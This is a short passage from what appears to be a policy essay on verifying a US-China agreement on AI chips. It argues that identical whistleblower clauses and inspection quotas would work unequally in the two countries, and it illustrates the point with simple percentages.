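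Identical checks can also have unequal effects. American employees can speak to journalists and sue their employers much more safely than Chinese employees can, so the same whistleblower clause would probably expose more cheating in the US than in China. The limit of 20 inspections a year would have the opposite effect. If China had 200 suspicious sites in the US and the US had 50 in China, Chinese inspectors could visit 10% of theirs each year, while American inspectors could visit 40%. A quota based on the number of chips in each country would require the US to accept more inspections than China, but would give both governments a more equal chance of catching the other cheating.
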